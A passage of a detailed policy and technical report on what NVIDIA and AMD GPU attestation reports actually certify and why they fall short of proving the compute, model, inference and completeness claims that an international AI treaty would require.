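# What GPU attestation reports certify and the workload claims an AI treaty would need

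## Attestation reports and what a treaty would ask of them

GPU attestation lets a remote party check the identity and condition of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. On request, the chip returns a short signed document, the attestation report, which identifies the chip and lists its firmware and settings at that moment. NVIDIA and AMD both offer the feature on their data-center GPUs. A typical user is a company that rents GPUs in someone else's building and wants to check the machine before sending it private data.

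By itself, an attestation report does not identify the process, the container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) or the AI model that was running on the GPU. NVIDIA describes it as proof that genuine hardware is running authentic NVIDIA firmware in an isolated environment. The firmware hashes would be the same whether the GPU spent the day training a very large model, answering chatbot queries or doing nothing.

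Advocates of international agreements on AI want to limit how much computing goes into training a model, or which models a company may run. Rival states would probably accept such limits only if they could check them. Checking them requires proof of a workload claim, a statement about what a machine computed, but an attestation report covers only the state of the machine.

### How a chip proves its state

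Attestation relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A measurement is a hash that a device computes and records for a piece of its firmware, software or configuration.

A program cannot be trusted to measure itself, because a tampered version could return the hash of the original. The chain of measurements has to begin with something an attacker cannot easily change, called the root of trust. This part of the chip holds a key fixed at manufacture, and every later check depends on it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, illustrates the chain with a simple computer. Code in read-only memory hashes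 the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system kernel. The read-only code signs its record of the bootloader, or keeps that record in tamper-proof storage, so that a corrupted bootloader cannot rewrite the record.

The exchange with the outside party then goes as follows.

1. The verifier sends the device a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. The device puts the nonce and its measurements into one document and signs it with a private key that stays inside the chip.
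3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the device's key up to the manufacturer's. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
4. The verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects.

The nonce prevents an operator from saving a good report and returning it months later. Birkholz and colleagues call the device the attester, and they call the party that acts on the result, such as a bank deciding whether to open a connection, the relying party. The relying party and the verifier can be the same organisation. NVIDIA runs one online service for its GPUs that appraises reports, another that supplies Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which are its files of reference values, and a third that gives the current status of certificates.

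A measurement is informative only if someone has supplied a reference value to compare it with. NVIDIA can publish hashes for its firmware because it wrote it, but nobody publishes the hash of a model still in training, which changes with every update to the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the kernel could extend the chain by measuring an application, and the evidence would then include an entry for it. Proposals for workload certificates, which are signed records of the code, data and model in a job, follow the same logic.

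The measurements also cover the launch and very little of what happens afterwards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation in the standard way, as a signed measurement of the software that the machine loaded at launch. If that software is a general environment, such as an operating system with a Python interpreter, an operator can then run almost anything in it without changing the launch measurement.

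Secure boot is easily confused with attestation. Attestation records what started and leaves the judgment to the verifier, whereas secure boot makes the chip refuse system software that nobody has approved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats tamper-evident secure boot as the prerequisite for any verification that relies on the chips themselves. Approved system software could constrain a chip for as long as it runs, while an attestation report only describes the chip at one moment. Today the chip's vendor normally gives the approval.

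### Confidential computing

NVIDIA presents attestation as a required step for confidential computing, a mode in which hardware protects code and data from the machine's operator. The customer's code runs in a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never holds. The GPU boots into a matching state, and encryption covers both the link between CPU and GPU and the NVLink connections among GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a setup in which the customer checks the GPU's attestation report and a signed quote from the CPU (an Intel processor with the TDX feature) that contains the measurement of the virtual machine. The GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed.

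In this commercial setting, the customer owns the program and the model, and so already knows what will run. In one use case in Birkholz and colleagues, the owner of a machine learning model releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. The owner needs to learn only whether the machine is safe. Under a treaty, the party that chose the program is the one under suspicion, and an inspector may know the machine well but have no idea what program it is running. Confidential computing also prevents the inspector, like everyone else, from looking inside.

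Attestation can help the inspector if both sides agree on a program in advance. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted tests, and the hardware releases both only to a program whose code each side has read. The output is a signed result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, but they expect current implementations to be hackable.

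### Four claims that can be true or false

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover tries to show that it has kept the rules, and the verifier checks. The prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. It first declares what it did. The verifier can check a declaration only if it specifies a quantity, a period and a set of chips, as the four claims below do.

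| Claim | Wording | Quantity | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compute claim | The training of model M used fewer than X FLOP. | Arithmetic operations, added up over all chips in an agreed number format | From the first update of the weights to the finished M | Every chip that took part, at any site |
| (b) Model claim | The model that ran in job J is M. | Identity of the weights | From the loading of the weights to the last output of J | The chips assigned to J |
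| (c) Inference claim | Job J was inference, not training. | Whether the job changed any model's weights | The whole of J | The chips assigned to J and any that exchange data with them |
| (d) Completeness claim | No job ran other than the declared ones. | Jobs, or chip-hours, that no declaration accounts for (must be zero) | The whole reporting period, without breaks | Every chip on an agreed register |

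Other authors list more claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, adds the location of chips and the provenance of training data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add the training techniques. The four claims in the table are the ones a limit on training would depend on.

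The compute claim looks the simplest but depends on the most definitions. It is a total of floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas FLOP/s is a speed, and it needs a rule for which operations to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), puts such rules into a draft treaty, the most detailed text of its kind among those cited here. Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches that update parameters. The draft counts FLOP either as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or as the raw number in whatever format the run used, whichever is higher. A developer therefore gains nothing by moving to 8-bit arithmetic, and a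 verifier who has a bare count of operations still needs to know the format.

For the model claim, the parties would have to agree on what counts as the same model. If an operator rounds the weights of M to a lower precision to cut running costs, the hash of the file changes, although users might notice little difference. Light fine-tuning also changes the hash, and may remove the safeguards that made M acceptable. An inspector cannot tell these cases apart from the hashes alone.

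Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run gives a clear test of the inference claim, which is whether any parameters changed. The test is harder to apply to a single job, because the job may be part of a larger training run. For example, chips in one building could generate practice answers that chips in another use to update the weights. Taken alone, the first chips are doing inference. The table therefore includes any chips with which the job exchanges data.

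The model claim is a positive statement, and one trustworthy record of the job could establish it. The other claims are negative statements. The compute claim is that the prover did no more training than it declared, the inference claim is that weights did not change, and the completeness claim is that there were no other jobs. Each is true only if the activity it rules out never happened on any of the chips it covers during the period, and no collection of snapshots can show that. A verifier who asks ten thousand GPUs for a report every morning learns the state of each one at only one moment in the day.

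### Where the number X comes from

The best-known figure for X comes from the EU AI Act, which is a regulation on companies and not a treaty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It also had a separate test for large clusters, based on a speed of 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. A later order revoked it in January 2025.

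Developers supplied the compute figures themselves under these rules. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK, whose scheme is voluntary, all lack an independent technical means of checking that a reported total is correct or that a developer has disclosed all its runs.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training everywhere above 10^24 FLOP, its Strict Threshold. It would cap post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, at 10^23 FLOP, and the same cap would apply to all training of models that predate the agreement. Developers would need permission to train between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody would check training below 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art as of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. The EU line is ten times the Strict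 Threshold and a thousand times the Monitored Threshold.

Post-training has its own compute limit, so a verifier checking the compute claim must know whether the model was trained from scratch or built on an existing one. Using 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further breaks the rule, but using the same amount to train a new model from scratch is legal with approval.

The total compute a set of chips can perform, measured in FLOP, depends on how long they run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, notes that drafters can define a threshold as either total compute or processing speed, and that either way the agreement has to specify which chip types it tracks. Scher and colleagues use both kinds of threshold. They would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, where an H100 is an NVIDIA GPU rated at 990 trillion 16-bit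 operations per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed they reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over seven days, 10^24 in two years and 10^25 in twenty. Ten thousand H100s would pass 10^25 in twelve days. Real runs get less than the rated speed, so they would take longer.

The draft would demand far more evidence than signed firmware hashes. Before a run above the Monitored Threshold, the developer must hand over all training code, all training data and an estimate of the run's FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. Each state must keep a register of its larger clusters, listing their location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects, and update it at least every 90 days. Methods for monitoring chip use include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms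 and rerunning declared jobs. If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues doubt that remote attestation could replace inspectors. They regard it as an early-stage technology and expect that owners could get around it as long as nobody knows where the chips are, for instance by declining to install the firmware update that enables it. This objection is strongest for chips that no verifier has located, because a verifier could easily notice if a GPU in a declared building stopped responding.

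### The verification subgoals of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues take a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and adapt it to AI. Their goal is to confirm that large-scale AI development and deployment comply with the rules, and they split it into four subgoals.

- 1.A: The declared uses of AI compute are accurate, meaning that the prover did the training or deployment it described.
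- 1.B: Those uses, assuming the declarations are accurate, have the properties that the rules require.
- 2.A: The declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses.
- 2.B: There are no undeclared large-scale clusters that someone could use for violations.

If all four hold, every large-scale use is declared and compliant, so no large-scale violation is left. The verifier can work on all four in parallel. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring the traffic in and out of a cluster, uses the same numbering and leaves 1.B and 2.B to others.

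The model claim belongs to 1.A, which Baker and colleagues subdivide into training, inference and non-AI uses. The inference claim also belongs to 1.A if the prover has declared the job. The completeness claim belongs to 2.A when it covers only the chips on the register, and to 2.B when it also covers whether the register is complete.

To verify the compute claim, the verifier has to confirm that the declared run took place as described (1.A) and that its total is under X (1.B). It also has to check for undeclared training. For example, a prover could train M for a month at a hidden site, move the weights to a registered site for a second month of training, and declare only the second month. Every record of that month can be genuine even though the declared total is false. The verifier could catch this by demanding a training history that goes back to random starting weights, or by finding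 the hidden chips. If the prover instead did the first month on registered chips and left it out of the declaration, the relevant check would be 2.A.

A regime is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational cheater picks the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If a verifier would detect false declarations nine times in ten and hidden clusters three times in ten, it should plan on a three-in-ten chance of detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues note that a prover could also split a violation into pieces, each below the threshold for its subgoal. They propose a buffer, such as setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall one.

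The draft agreement also covers much smaller training runs than this framework is designed to verify. By "large-scale", Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full rated speed for sixty days perform about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU threshold and ten times the Strict Threshold. A verification system built to that specification could miss a run that the draft prohibits, and would be of little use at 10^22 FLOP. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking small-scale use would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing. The choice of X therefore also determines how precise the measurement must be.

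### What governments have agreed so far

No international agreement in force appears to require proof of any of the four claims. In April 2026, Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The closest development since then is a dialogue between the United States and China, announced in September 2026 and due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a compute limit, a chip register or any form of verification.

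Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, ahead of the Shenzhen meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the aims of the talks as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks include that understanding. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

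## What NVIDIA and AMD reports certify

NVIDIA introduced attestation for confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. AMD advertises similar features for its Instinct GPUs. NVIDIA has published its checking procedure and the fields of the result, but most of the underlying software is closed source. To find out how it works, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, modified the one open-source component, the driver module that runs in the operating system's kernel, and recorded its traffic with an H100. They label their account of anything they could not observe as speculation.

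### Checking one NVIDIA report

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes NVIDIA's procedure, which begins when the verifier's software generates a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU adds the nonce to its evidence before signing. NVIDIA's online service also keeps a 24-hour record of the nonces it has processed for each device and rejects a repeat if it reaches the same server. An inspector must go further and choose the nonce, because a prover whose own software picks the nonces can prepare reports for them in advance.

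Next the verifier checks whose key signed the report. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the signing key, and the device identity certificate, which is unique to that GPU. The kernel driver supplies the other three, for the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. An attacker might control the driver, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It then verifies the signatures up the chain and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

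The private identity key is stored in fuses on the chip, and Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies during manufacture. The identity key signs the certificate for a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. When the chip resets, code in read-only memory loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware, measures certain security fuses, and derives the attestation key from the measurements. Nertney calls this derivation deterministic, so the same chip in the same state presumably gets the same key after every reset, and the key does not reveal how often the chip has restarted. It is unclear which security processor on the chip produces the reports, because NVIDIA's patents name one and an NVIDIA presentation names another. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless, since both processors are inside the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway.

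Once the verifier has validated the certificate chain, it requests the report and checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate. The report follows SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard by which devices prove their identity and list their measurements. It contains 64 measurement records, each with a format code, a size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also contains what SPDM calls an opaque block, whose layout each vendor defines. NVIDIA uses the block to identify the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the GPU's flash memory.

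The verifier uses the driver and VBIOS versions in the report's opaque block to work out the names of two Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It downloads these files of reference values from NVIDIA and checks each one's certificate chain and signature. A GPU with two-year-old firmware can therefore pass, because the verifier compares it with reference values for that same firmware. NVIDIA can block a bad version by revoking the certificate behind its manifest, which makes the online service reject the report. An inspector who wants to exclude versions that NVIDIA hasn't revoked needs a list of acceptable versions.

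The verifier then compares the records with the values that the two files allow. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself.

NVIDIA's online service reports the verification result as a signed token with an expiry time, which a third party can check without repeating the procedure. Nertney also describes a policy engine in the service that lets an owner accept a device when some measurements do not match but the owner knows why. A device can therefore pass despite mismatched measurements, so an inspector has to know which policy was applied.

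According to Gu and colleagues, the user can then switch the GPU to its ready state. Under a treaty, the user is the prover and could make that switch even if no inspector had seen the report.

### The 31 fields of the result

NVIDIA calls the fields of the result "claims", but these are different from workload claims. Version 3.0 of the list, in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, has six overall fields: the list version, the issuer, the subject, the nonce, a true-or-false verdict, and a digest of the detailed results. It also has 31 detailed fields in eight groups.

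| Group | Fields | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 5 | Hardware model, unique identifier, firmware manufacturer, architecture check, issuer of the token |
| Versions | 2 | Driver version, VBIOS version |
| Certificates | 5 | Status of the three certificate chains (for the report and for each manifest), a match between the firmware identifier in the certificate and the report, a warning if a certificate is on hold |
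| The signed report | 4 | Whether the verifier could parse it, whether the signature is valid, the nonce, whether the nonce matches |
| Reference files | 11 | Whether the verifier could fetch, validate and read the two manifests, and whether they fit the GPU's versions |
| Comparison | 1 | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
| Settings | 2 | Secure boot on or off, debugging on or off |
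| Links to switches | 1 | Identifiers of connections from the GPU to NVSwitches, the chips that join GPUs into one network (optional) |

Ten of the 31 fields describe the GPU. The other 21 concern the check itself, for example whether the certificate-status service returned a fresh response. No field records the name of a process or container, the hash of a weight file, the number of operations, the running time, the energy use or the number of restarts.

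In NVIDIA's description of the comparison, "runtime measurements" means the hashes that the GPU returns when asked, as opposed to the reference values on file. It does not mean measurements of programs running on the GPU. The records that the verifier compares cannot include a customer's model, because NVIDIA publishes their reference values in advance and for all customers, so a record that changed with the model would fail for everyone. The manifests may leave some of the 64 records without a reference value, and NVIDIA could in principle put other things there, but the forum reply mentions only the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads.

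The fields fit one part of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues fairly well, its register of clusters. The hardware model confirms the chip type, and a count of distinct identifiers confirms the quantity. Checking serial numbers would require a table linking them to NVIDIA's identifiers. The switch field covers part of the interconnects. No field gives the location.

Newer versions of the list do not come any closer to describing workloads. Version 2.0 had 27 detailed fields. Version 3.0 added four, but three of them cover conditions that used to be part of other fields, and only the fourth, on switch links, adds new information. The list is also out of date, since NVIDIA's definition of the architecture check still requires an Ampere or Hopper GPU, although the company supports confidential computing on Blackwell.

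### A report that passes and a report that fails

Suppose an inspector sends a fresh nonce to a declared H100. The result lists driver 550.90.07 and VBIOS 96.00.9F.00.01, the sample versions in NVIDIA's guide. The verdict is true, the certificates are valid, the nonce and measurements match, secure boot is on and debugging is off.

The inspector now knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with a particular identity signed this report after the nonce was sent, that the GPU was running the firmware NVIDIA released under the reported version numbers, and that its debugging functions were disabled at the time. The prover therefore cannot have registered the H100 as a weaker model, declared a chip that does not exist, or replaced the firmware with an altered version that misreports the chip's settings. The inspector has learned nothing about the four workload claims.

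Attestation can fail at any step, and many failures have ordinary causes. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software lists a missing root certificate file as one possible cause of a failed certificate check and recommends reinstalling the software. If the nonce does not match, it recommends trying again. A general version of the guide explains that the search for a manifest fails if confidential computing does not support the installed driver or VBIOS, and advises users to stop using those versions.

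A mismatch in the measurements is more serious, since it is the one result that altered firmware ought to produce. But honest users can get one too. Google Cloud's help page *Confidential VM attestation* lists as a known issue that GPU attestation can fail with a mismatch in the record at index 9. Google says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA and, until then, advises customers to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. Rebooting from inside the virtual machine does not help.

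In such a case the nonce, certificates, signature and manifests can all be in order. Of the 64 records, 63 may be fine, while the hash in the remaining one is not on the list of allowed values. An inspector would want to know what record 9 measures, but NVIDIA does not appear to have published this. The manifests use generic names, such as Measurement_9, that do not identify the component. The record could cover a piece of firmware, which someone may then have tampered with, or it could equally cover a setting that a previous session left behind. The workaround suggests a leftover setting, because the mismatch survives a reboot of the guest system but not a full stop. That is a guess, though, and a full stop may also move the customer to a different physical machine.

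NVIDIA does publish a list of what each measurement index covers for some of its network cards. In NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, index 1 is the firmware version, index 2 is a hash of the firmware of one of the card's processors, and index 3 is a hash of the configuration that the equipment manufacturer chose. An inspector who found a mismatch at index 3 would know to ask the manufacturer about the configuration. If the mismatch were at index 2, the inspector would ask who had changed the firmware. With a GPU, the inspector can only send the index number to NVIDIA and wait for an explanation.

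Version 1.0 of the remote verifier's fields included a list of the mismatching indexes, with the measured and expected values. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 report only success or failure. An inspector who receives only the token can learn that some record was wrong but not which one, so he should also ask for the raw report.

Even a low rate of unexplained failures could undermine inspections. If one report in a thousand failed for a harmless reason, daily checks of ten thousand GPUs would produce about ten failures a day, each of which would look like tampering. Inspectors would soon start accepting the explanation that a restart fixed the problem, and a prover who had altered the firmware could give the same explanation.

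### What confidential-computing mode adds

The H100's confidential computing mode can be set to off, on or developer. When it is off, the GPU works normally. When it is on, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the CPU and closes its side channels. The developer setting keeps the encryption but leaves open the paths that profiling tools need. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, chooses the setting. The choice takes effect after a reset, during which the GPU locks and erases its memory.

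NVIDIA built GPU attestation for confidential-computing mode. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, told a confidential computing conference in June that the company was extending it to other modes and to out-of-band attestation, which does not go through the host's operating system. Until such extensions are widespread, a treaty that relies on attestation may in effect require provers to run their clusters in confidential-computing mode. The 31 fields contain no separate entry for the mode. The mode may be among the settings covered by the hashed records, but an inspector without a map of the indexes would have to trust NVIDIA on this.

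The mode itself adds control over who can reach the GPU. A firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that can cover about 90% of its memory. The GPU and the driver inside the confidential VM agree on a master secret, from which they derive the keys for each channel between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for the H100. The GPU checks the integrity of the commands it receives, so it accepts work only from the VM that set up the session.

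Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host. They read a 16-megabyte window of registers in steps of four bytes, on an ordinary H100 and on one in confidential mode. The ordinary GPU returned actual values for 7.94% of the addresses. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero and only 1,042 returned a value. They asked NVIDIA what those 1,042 addresses are for.

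An inspector who ran monitoring software on the host would read the same zeros. NVIDIA also disables the chip's performance counters when the mode is fully on.

If all of a GPU's work comes from one virtual machine, an inspector may be able to learn about the workload from evidence about that virtual machine. The GPU's report does not link the two, because none of its fields identifies the virtual machine or the CPU. The link depends on software inside the virtual machine that checks the GPU before using it, and the inspector needs a separate attestation of that software.

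Provers will care how much confidential computing mode slows their workloads. Nertney reported in 2023 that the GPU computes and reads its own memory at full speed in this mode, but that the CPU's encryption speed limits traffic between the CPU and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes per second. This limit hardly slows jobs that do a lot of arithmetic on little input. For Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed, which is a vendor's best case.

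### From one GPU to a whole rack

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, so an inspector needs to know how many one protected system can contain. NVIDIA raised the maximum from one GPU to eight within the Hopper generation, kept it at eight for Blackwell, and advertises 72 for Vera Rubin. The table's Hopper and Blackwell entries come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), and its Vera Rubin entries come from NVIDIA's product pages.

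| System | Largest protected group | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 GPU | Encrypted by software | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 NVSwitches | Encrypted by software | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted by software, or by hardware with a compatible CPU | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted (advertised) | Encrypted (advertised) |

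With software encryption, the virtual machine and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that anyone on the host can read. Blackwell's hardware alternative avoids copying data through the buffer by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, but the CPU, firmware and driver must also support it.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode puts all eight GPUs of a server into one confidential VM but leaves the NVLink connections among them unencrypted, which NVIDIA says improves performance. The 2023 white paper had described encrypted transfers between Hopper GPUs, but it included a disclaimer that early releases might not support everything in it. When Gu and colleagues ran their experiments, NVIDIA's software still allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. An inspector should therefore rely on the documents for the installed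 release, not on the announcement of the GPU generation.

With several GPUs, attestation also has to cover the hardware connecting them. NVIDIA says that in Protected PCIe mode, attestation measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. The optional field for switch links is probably used for this. NVIDIA's list describes the field's entries as physical data interfaces, but Nertney uses the same abbreviation, PDI, for the identifier embedded in every chip. If the entries are chip identifiers, a verifier can check that all eight GPUs list the same four switches and that those switches have produced valid reports.

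Vera Rubin extends this to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a "unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them, and according to VentureBeat's coverage of the 2026 launch, every bus in the rack is encrypted. NVIDIA describes the system as in full production. These are product descriptions, and the company's engineers were more cautious in June 2026, when Nertney and Gilson presented it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. Their open problems included binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

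Relay and substitution attacks both use genuine hardware. In a relay attack, a machine that receives the inspector's nonce forwards it to a genuine GPU somewhere else and passes back the answer. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and every field correctly describes the GPU that signed, but the inspector is wrong about which machine that GPU is in. In a substitution attack, the operator swaps one genuine part for another after the check, or presents a part from a different system. Either attack could cause a customer's private data to end up on an unprotected machine. A prover under a treaty could use a relay to make a GPU at a hidden site appear to be in the declared building, while the declared slot is empty or holds a chip doing something else.

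Even the largest group is small next to a training cluster. Ten thousand GPUs make up 1,250 groups of eight, or 139 of the Vera Rubin racks. Attestation can prove the condition of each group, but whether the 139 racks worked on one model or 139 depends on the data they exchanged over the network.

### What switches and network cards attest

NVIDIA's network equipment has its own attestation. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the devices that support it: the NVLink 6 switch chip, three generations of ConnectX network cards (7, 8 and 9), and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. Like the GPUs, these devices use SPDM. NVIDIA publishes their reference values in CoRIM, an open format for compact reference manifests, and encourages others to write their own verifiers.

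The documentation for these devices is better than for the GPUs. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* describes the measurements and marks which indexes the reference file includes, so a verifier knows in advance which records it can compare and which have no expected value.

Some parts of a server cannot measure themselves, so NVIDIA gives each one a small external chip, its root of trust, which measures both itself and the part. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* covers four such parts: the NVSwitch, the CPU's startup firmware, a programmable logic chip, and the baseboard management controller, a small computer that technicians use to administer the server remotely. The management controller collects the results, so requests for them pass through a machine that the operator administers. NVIDIA provides one set of reference values for a server's two NVSwitches because both should run the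 same firmware except during brief updates. An inspector who requests measurements during an update could therefore see one switch fail even though nobody has tampered with it.

Together, these reports could show that a cluster's network consists of genuine parts with known firmware and configuration. That would help an inspector compare the installed interconnects with the register, or confirm that a network card runs firmware that blocks certain connections, if anyone wrote such firmware. The firmware version and hashes do not show how much data a card moved or where it went, so they would be the same whether two racks exchanged weight updates all month or never communicated.

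### AMD Instinct

AMD's Instinct line is the main alternative to NVIDIA's data-center GPUs in this comparison. Most of what AMD has published about attestation on these GPUs, at least in its product literature, is a sentence or two in a brochure. AMD's brochure for the MI350 Series lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which "verifies GPU authenticity to prevent unauthorized access". The brochure for the MI350P, a plug-in card for ordinary servers (AMD (2026)), has nearly the same wording.

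DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is an industry standard, so the feature probably works the way the standard describes. At startup, the chip combines a secret fixed in its hardware with a hash of the first layer of firmware and derives a key from them. Different firmware gives a different key. Altered firmware could report false measurements, but it would not have the key that matches the certificate. NVIDIA's attestation key, which the H100 derives anew at each reset, is based on a similar idea. It is unclear from the phrase "platform-level" whether each GPU has its own identity or a board of eight shares one, which matters to an inspector counting chips.

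A GPU can join a confidential VM only if the two have a protected path between them. AMD's brochure says that the MI350P and EPYC 9005 CPUs together keep applications and data inside encrypted execution environments, using SEV, AMD's technology for confidential VMs. This implies that the GPU can join a confidential VM, but the brochure does not explain how the two exchange data. They may use SEV-TIO, an AMD extension that Gu and colleagues describe from the CPU side. With SEV-TIO, the VM checks the device's identity and measurements and decides whether to trust it. If it does, the CPU allows the device to read and write the VM's private memory directly. The GPU must also support SEV-TIO, and the brochure does not mention the extension. AMD adds in the small print that some of its technologies may need activation by a third party and that features vary by operating system.

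AMD also documents SR-IOV, which divides a physical GPU into virtual ones so that several virtual machines can share it. A July 2026 guide from AMD (2026) explains how to assign MI350 and MI355 GPUs to virtual machines this way, including all eight GPUs of a server in one step. SR-IOV isolates tenants from one another and is easy to mistake for confidential computing, but on its own it does not hide a tenant's data from the host or provide signed evidence to an outsider.

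| Feature | What AMD advertises for the MI350 Series | What the brochures leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Helps ensure that only trusted firmware runs | Who approves firmware, and whether a report shows that secure boot was on |
| Attestation | DICE identity and attestation verify that the GPU is genuine | Report format, meaning of each index, reference values, revocation checks |
| Confidential VM | MI350P with EPYC 9005 CPUs protects data in use | The path between GPU and virtual machine, and the software versions it needs |
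| Links between GPUs | Infinity Fabric link security helps protect the traffic | Whether all links are encrypted, and in which configurations |

AMD may answer these questions in other documents, or privately to large customers. It has answered them publicly for the Alveo MA35D, a video accelerator card. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes the card's measurements and includes a worked example of a reference file, with the key that ties each value to its index. One measurement consists of the version numbers of three firmware components in a fixed order, three bytes each. A verifier could write a checking program from this documentation. If AMD published the same for Instinct, an inspector could check an AMD cluster in much the same way as an NVIDIA one, and would better understand what a mismatch meant.

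The brochures cover only the MI350 Series. An inspector who finds the older MI300 on a register should ask AMD which of these features it has before relying on them. For both series, the advertised features concern the GPU's authenticity, its firmware and the protection of its data. Neither AMD nor NVIDIA advertises a signed record of which model ran or how much arithmetic the GPU performed.

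## Showing which model ran or was trained

Of the four workload claims, the claim that job J ran model M comes closest to being verifiable with existing hardware. Hashing a model file is routine, but proving that the GPU ran that file is harder. The host, meaning the CPU and the software that sends work to the GPU, chooses the file, and the GPU's report covers almost none of the host.

### The driver gap

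In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum describes changing the kernel module of NVIDIA's driver while working on something else. GPU attestation still passed with the changed module loaded, because the "driver" reference values do not cover the module.

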